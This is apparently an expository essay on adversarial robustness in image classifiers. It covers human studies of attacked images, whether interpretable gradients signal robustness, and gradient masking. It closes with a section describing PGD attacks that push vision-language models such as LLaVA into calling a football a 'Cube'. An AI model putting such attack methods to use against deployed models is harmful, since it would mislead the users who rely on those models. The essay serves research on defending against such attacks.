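Two pictures are too few to show how often this happens, and a short list of options makes agreement easier. Someone who would have called a blurry picture "a field" or said "no idea" has to pick one of the listed options. Some of the successful attacks printed in the critics' corrected paper have come to resemble the new class, while others still look like the original.

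The best estimate of how often attacks within the bound spoil a picture comes from a conventional, adversarially trained model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, misclassifying 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the attacked versions of those images, marking each answer as high or low confidence.

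They counted a picture as still valid if at least two of the four human raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, or 28% of the model's failures, were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the model, which is what Fort describes. The others no longer showed any clear object.

The effect Fort noticed is therefore real and occurs at the standard bound, but it is limited. In about 11% of the failures, people made the same mistake as the model, while in 72% they could still recognise the original class. Leaving out all the invalid pictures raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

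If 28% of the multi-resolution self-ensemble's failures on CIFAR-100 were also invalid, leaving them out would raise its robust accuracy from 13.6% to about 18%. Counting the deceptive ones as correct answers and leaving out only the unclear ones would raise it to about 27%, which is still not close to 48%. The true share of invalid failures could be quite different, because CIFAR-100 has many similar classes and the self-ensemble is another kind of model.

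The study has obvious weaknesses. It used only three human raters, all from the research team, and they saw the clean pictures after the attacked ones. People also make mistakes on clean pictures of this size. Still, the raters were on average 25 percentage points more accurate on the clean pictures, so the attacks clearly had some effect on the raters.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo ran a much more careful experiment in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They recruited 119 people online and showed them attacked photographs for a fifth of a second each. After each photograph, participants chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, which changed position on the screen every time. Some trials used unaltered photographs. Others used only a circle or a triangle, which let the researchers estimate how often each person answered at random and correct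 for it.

Attacks designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but with attacks of the same size designed on an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category at the strongest setting in the main comparison. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The effect hardly changed for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so brief viewing does not explain it.

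This supports part of Fort's argument. Attacks that change what people see seem to come from robust models, so if his stronger self-ensembles are fairly robust, more of their failures may be of this kind. But the experiment measured the size of changes differently. It used photographs 224 pixels square and limited the L2 norm of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value), with a limit of 30 at the strongest setting. The usual bound lets each colour value change by up to 8/255, and changing every value by that much gives an L2 norm of only about 12. The most dramatic results therefore involve changes about two and a half times as large as the largest the usual bound permits.

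Gaziv and colleagues also found that people typically needed about twice as strong a change as the robust network to be equally confused. Many attacks just strong enough to fool such a model should therefore not change people's answers.

Nobody has yet done this kind of experiment on the multi-resolution self-ensemble. It would need a random sample of all successful attacks within 8/255, since a few striking pictures could come from a set in which most attacks look like noise. The raters should know neither the model's answer nor the purpose of the study, and should choose between the original class, the model's class, several other classes and "unclear". To separate the effect of the attack from the difficulty of recognising anything in a picture 32 pixels wide, they would also need to classify the unaltered pictures and copies with random noise of the same size. No rater should see two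 versions of the same photograph. Attacks on a standard network and an adversarially trained one should be included for comparison. The most useful result would be the share of successful attacks after which people still give the original answer, because those are failures of the model by any definition.

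## Whether interpretable attacks show that a model is robust

Zhang and colleagues' own attacks removed most of the model's reported robustness, and they concluded that interpretability can help build intuition for a defence but is "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". They had found the images persuasive at first because the model appeared to rely on features that people use, as robust models do. Gradient masking also seemed less of a worry, since an attack that turns a blank picture into something cat-like has evidently made progress against the model.

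It is unclear why the model's gradients were good enough to draw a cat but too poor for AutoAttack to find adversarial examples that existed within 8/255.

### Long attacks and short ones

The plots of the loss surface explain much of this. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the loss over many runs of the model, the surface became fairly smooth on a large scale but still had small spikes up close. An attack with a large bound can follow the broad slope, while the spikes get in the way of an attack limited to 8/255.

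As an invented example, suppose that the cat score rises by 1, on average, as a picture moves 128 steps towards a cat, and that bumps in the surface push the score up or down by as much as 0.1. The bumps hardly matter over the full distance, but over the first 8 steps the score rises by only about 0.06, which the bumps can easily hide.

Fixed bumps could trap a long attack near its start. But most of the bumps in this model come from its random noise and shifts, which change on every run and so largely cancel over 400 steps. Kaur and colleagues found that long attacks tolerate noise well when they drew images with their noise-smoothed networks. One noisy copy of the picture per step gave only slightly less developed images than 20, and using more than 20 made no clear difference. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that their attack on Fort's model, when limited to changes of 8/255, kept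 improving up to about 100 runs per step. The models were different, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

Most of the images seem to come from the network without its layer ensemble, so CrossMax, the other source of masking, may not have been used to make them. If it wasn't, the images are not evidence that CrossMax leaves gradients intact.

The images are good evidence that the model uses some human-like features, but much weaker evidence that it uses only those, and an attacker needs just one other feature that works. Some of the successful attacks that Zhang and colleagues printed are clearly interpretable, such as the change that turns a cat into a dog, but others are not, which fits a model that uses both kinds of feature.

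ME-Net, a defence that Yuzhe Yang and colleagues published in 2019, is an earlier case. It deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the picture with a technique called matrix estimation before classifying it. Attacks on it also looked interpretable, but it was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues describe its remaining robustness on CIFAR-10 as low. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the early experiments lacked examples like these, in which a model of unusual design had recognisable attacks and little robustness.

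### Training a network to have interpretable gradients

The strongest evidence on Fort's side comes from Ganz and colleagues. Their test needed a way to produce aligned gradients without any robust training, so they added a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{c}\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f(x)_c,\; g(x,c)\right)\right].$$

Here $f(x)_c$ is the network's score for class *c*, and $g(x,c)$ is a target direction that should make picture *x* look more like class *c*. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, so the added term is zero when every class's gradient points exactly along its target. The number *λ* sets the weight of this term. Training uses no attacked images.

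The difficulty is finding the targets. Ganz and colleagues tried three crude ones, which point from the picture towards a single example of the class, the average of the class, or the most similar training image in the class. A more principled target came from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Such a model can estimate which changes make a noisy picture $x_t$ more plausible in general, and which make it more plausible as a member of class *c*. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the direction that makes the class more probable:

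$$\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t).$$

The table gives results for a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Both robust accuracies come from AutoAttack. The last column uses an L2 bound of 0.5, with colour values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned: one example per class | 79.46% | 13.50% | 46.63% |
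| Aligned: class average | 81.41% | 11.24% | 47.25% |
| Aligned: most similar image | 80.65% | 7.51% | 42.12% |
| Aligned: diffusion model | 78.56% | 23.97% | 55.39% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 82.49% | 37.59% | 56.57% |

Raising robust accuracy from zero to 24% at 8/255 without training on attacked images is a substantial gain. When Ganz and colleagues increased the degree of alignment by raising *λ*, the images from large-bound attacks became more recognisable and the networks became more robust. The effect appeared with other architectures and datasets, although robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 was only 8.24%. Adding the term to TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

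AutoAttack is more trustworthy here than it was for Fort's model, because these are conventional networks without random components and the full set of attacks includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Still, most attacks follow gradients, and this training shapes those gradients at pictures much like the ones where the attacks start, so an adaptive attack would be a valuable check. Ganz and colleagues ran seven further attacks from a standard library, but four of them only add random noise, blur the picture or lower its contrast.

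It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the meaning of the targets. Even pointing every gradient towards one arbitrary example of the class gave 13.5%, more than either of the other two crude targets. Training a network's gradients towards equally smooth but meaningless directions would help separate the effect of alignment from that of constraining the gradients in any way.

Better alignment also doesn't always go with higher robust accuracy. Ganz and colleagues judged that a vision transformer, a different type of network, had better-aligned gradients after training with the diffusion targets than after adversarial training. The version trained with diffusion targets was much more robust under the L2 bound, but at 8/255 it was slightly less robust than the adversarially trained version, with 22.1% accuracy against 24.62%.

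Zhang and colleagues cite this paper to support their remark that interpretable gradients do not necessarily imply robustness, although Ganz and colleagues conclude that the connection runs in both directions. The two sets of results are compatible. Ganz and colleagues showed that training a network's gradients to be meaningful tends to make it more robust, but a network that gets recognisable gradients in some other way may not become more robust.

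### Alignment is relative

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* offers an explanation of how alignment and robustness can come apart. Its starting point is that realistic pictures make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, and that this part resembles a thin curved surface, or manifold. From any picture, some small changes lead along the surface to other realistic pictures, and the rest lead off it. If *P* keeps only the part of a change that runs along the surface, the share of the gradient that points off it is

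$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \nabla f - P\,\nabla f \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}.$$

The paper proves that, for very small random noise, *ρ* equals another ratio: how strongly the model's output reacts to the off-surface part of the noise, compared with its reaction to all of it. So a gradient lies along the surface when the model is much less sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. (More precisely, the paper's hypothesis is that aligned gradients follow the part of the surface that matters for the class, ignoring things like backgrounds.)

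Because *ρ* is a ratio, it doesn't measure how sensitive the model is overall. For example, two models might both prefer the correct class by a margin of 1. In the first, the gradient of that margin has length 1 along the surface and 0.1 off it. In the second, the lengths are 10 and 1. Both models have a *ρ* of about 1%, and their gradients look identical once scaled for display. But if the margin falls at a steady rate, fooling the first model takes a change of length 1, and fooling the second takes a change of only 0.1.

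An L-infinity bound adds a further complication because it lets an attacker exploit thousands of tiny gradient entries at once. Suppose a gradient of length 1 has 3,072 entries, of which 300 form a recognisable shape and hold 99% of the squared length. The other 2,772 hold the remaining 1%, and the entries within each group are equal in size. Each entry outside the shape is then about thirty times smaller than one inside it, and would be nearly invisible in a picture of the gradient. The damage an attack does is roughly 8/255 times the sum of the entries' absolute values. That sum is 17.2 for the shape and 5.3 for the other entries, so almost a quarter of the damage comes from the nearly invisible part of the gradient.

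The idea that alignment is relative also fits how alignment rose and then fell in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments as robust training got stronger. While alignment rose, the networks became less sensitive to changes off the surface, but their sensitivity to realistic changes along the surface stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, they also became less sensitive to realistic changes, and both alignment and accuracy fell.

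Noise is one way to reach the favourable range, and it may be part of the reason why Fort's model has recognisable gradients. The noise-smoothed networks of Kaur and colleagues had aligned gradients without any adversarial training. Such a network also has some guaranteed robustness. Its answer cannot change under any alteration shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

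where *σ* is the strength of the noise, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average probabilities of the two leading classes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 0.2, the higher of the two strengths in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's paper, and probabilities of 99% and 1%, *R* is about 0.47. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74. A noise-smoothed network could thus have aligned gradients and a real guarantee that covers little more than a quarter of that length. It might be robust beyond its guarantee, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect it.

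Kaur and colleagues also compared images drawn with two kinds of smoothed network, one of which came from a training method with much better guaranteed accuracy. They saw no large difference in the quality of the images. This result bears directly on whether images can measure robustness.

### Recognisable images from ordinary networks

Sometimes the attack itself supplies the interpretability. Fort and Lakshminarayanan demonstrated this in the same paper, using seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Instead of adjusting the pixels of a change *δ* directly, they wrote it as a sum of components at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224,

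$$\delta = \sum_r U_r\, \delta_r,$$

where $U_r$ enlarges a component to full size, and adjusted all the components together. They also added random noise and small shifts at each step. The results looked like the target classes, and when they showed eight of them to GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, both models recognised all eight.

A further experiment added the parts of the attack one at a time. The target was a photograph of the University of Cambridge, and the model was CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise. Adding random noise to the attack gave a hint of structure, and adding random shifts brought out the shapes of buildings. Using all the resolutions as well made the picture completely recognisable.

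Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed this into an image generator that needs no training of its own. With three CLIP models and 100 steps, it produced volcanoes, city skylines and roughly correct national flags. Hobbyists had already used CLIP's scores to steer separate image generators soon after CLIP appeared in 2021, and they too found that randomly altering the picture helped.

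Fort and Whitaker suggest that an ability to generate images might serve as a proxy for robustness, but their own results count against this, at least when the search method can vary. They point out that small changes to the pixels can fool OpenAI's CLIP models, yet these fragile models produced some of the most recognisable images.

The chain rule shows why the extra resolutions help. Let *g* be the gradient with respect to the full-size picture. The gradient for each component is then $U_r^{\top} g$, and a step on all of them moves the picture along

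$$\sum_r U_r U_r^{\top} g.$$

If $U_r$ turns each coarse pixel into a block of identical fine pixels, $U_r^{\top}$ adds up the gradient over that block. One pixel of a 4×4 grid covers 64 pixels of a 32×32 picture. If the 64 gradient entries all equal 1, they add up to 64, whereas entries that are randomly 1 or −1 typically add up to about 8 or −8. The attack therefore favours broad changes over speckle.

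Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier does something similar to its own gradients. It receives copies of the picture of the form $U_r D_r x$, where $D_r$ shrinks the picture by averaging. If $g_r$ is the gradient with respect to each copy, the gradient with respect to the original picture is

$$\nabla_x f = \sum_{r \in \{32, 16, 8, 4\}} D_r^{\top} U_r^{\top} g_r.$$

For the 4-pixel copy, $U_r^{\top}$ adds up the gradient over a block of 64 pixels, and $D_r^{\top}$ gives each pixel one sixty-fourth of the sum, so all 64 receive the same value. The same happens over blocks of 16 pixels for the 8-pixel copy and blocks of 4 for the 16-pixel copy. Resizing methods that interpolate would soften the edges of the blocks, but the gradient would still contain broad patches, whatever the network had learned.

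The effect is weaker than in Direct Ascent Synthesis, because the classifier averages over each block instead of adding. If the entries of $g_4$ were random, averaging would shrink them to about an eighth of their size, and the fine copy's speckle would hide them. The patches stand out only if the network has learned to rely on its coarse copies. The strong noise in training probably encourages this, since it obscures fine detail more than broad shapes.

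An attacker who takes plain gradient steps against this classifier thus gets noise, shifts and several resolutions automatically, the same three ingredients that turned noise into a picture of Cambridge. This suggests that the input format supplies some of the interpretability that Fort and Lakshminarayanan attribute to robustness, although this is an inference from the algebra and needs an experiment. The network must also have learned what apples look like, because patches alone do not produce a picture of one, but the ordinary classifiers had evidently learned similar things.

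It also makes the paper's comparison with a standard ResNet152 less informative. A fairer comparison would have used the same noise, shifts and resolutions to attack that network.

### A test with equally accurate networks

Researchers could test this with the networks from the paper's learning-rate experiment, which have the same input format and similarly high clean accuracy but different robust accuracy. They could run identical attacks on pairs with equal clean accuracy and ask people who don't know which network is which to name what they see.

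If the fragile networks' images were just as recognisable, the input format and the noise would be the more likely explanation. If the images looked like noise instead, the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis would have passed a test it could easily have failed.

The robustness figures in this experiment come from only two of AutoAttack's attacks on 128 images, and the apparent difference between the networks could partly be due to gradient masking. An adaptive attack would first have to confirm that one network in each pair is really more robust. The comparison should include attacks within 8/255 as well as the larger, more striking ones.

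The learning rate may also affect the images independently of robustness, because a low rate changes the pretrained network less, and the features learned from ImageNet may produce better pictures. A second set of pairs could keep the learning rate the same by taking both networks from a single training run, one from the early peak in robust accuracy and one from after the decline. The later network would still have moved further from its pretrained state.

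### A ball that becomes a cube

More recent work that Fort co-authored supports the link from robustness to interpretability. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer questions about pictures. They showed each model a picture of a football, asked for the football's shape, and used PGD to look for a change to the picture, within a bound of 64/255, that would make the model answer "Cube".

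The successful change against LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training, looked like noise and left the ball round. The attack on Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, a related model with extensive adversarial training, reshaped the ball into something like a box. Under attack on four standard benchmarks, LLaVA-v1.5 scored 1.0 on average and Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 scored 61.5. PGD adjusted the pixels directly in both cases, so a multi-resolution search cannot explain why the changes looked different.

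McDonald and colleagues also made the attacker's task harder without retraining the models. They told each model that the ball was round and that it should trust this text over the picture if the two conflicted. Successful attacks on the robust model then produced a more convincing cube. In a wider set of twelve tasks, the average number of steps needed to fool the robust model rose from 25 without such an instruction to 63 when the prompt repeated the text five times. For the ordinary model, it rose only from 6 to 7.

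The cube is one example at eight times the usual bound, but it fits what Tsipras and colleagues had seen in adversarially trained classifiers. In both studies, the researchers started with models whose robustness they knew and looked at the attacks. Neither study included a fragile model whose design might make its attacks recognisable anyway, so neither tested whether recognisable attacks show that a model is robust.
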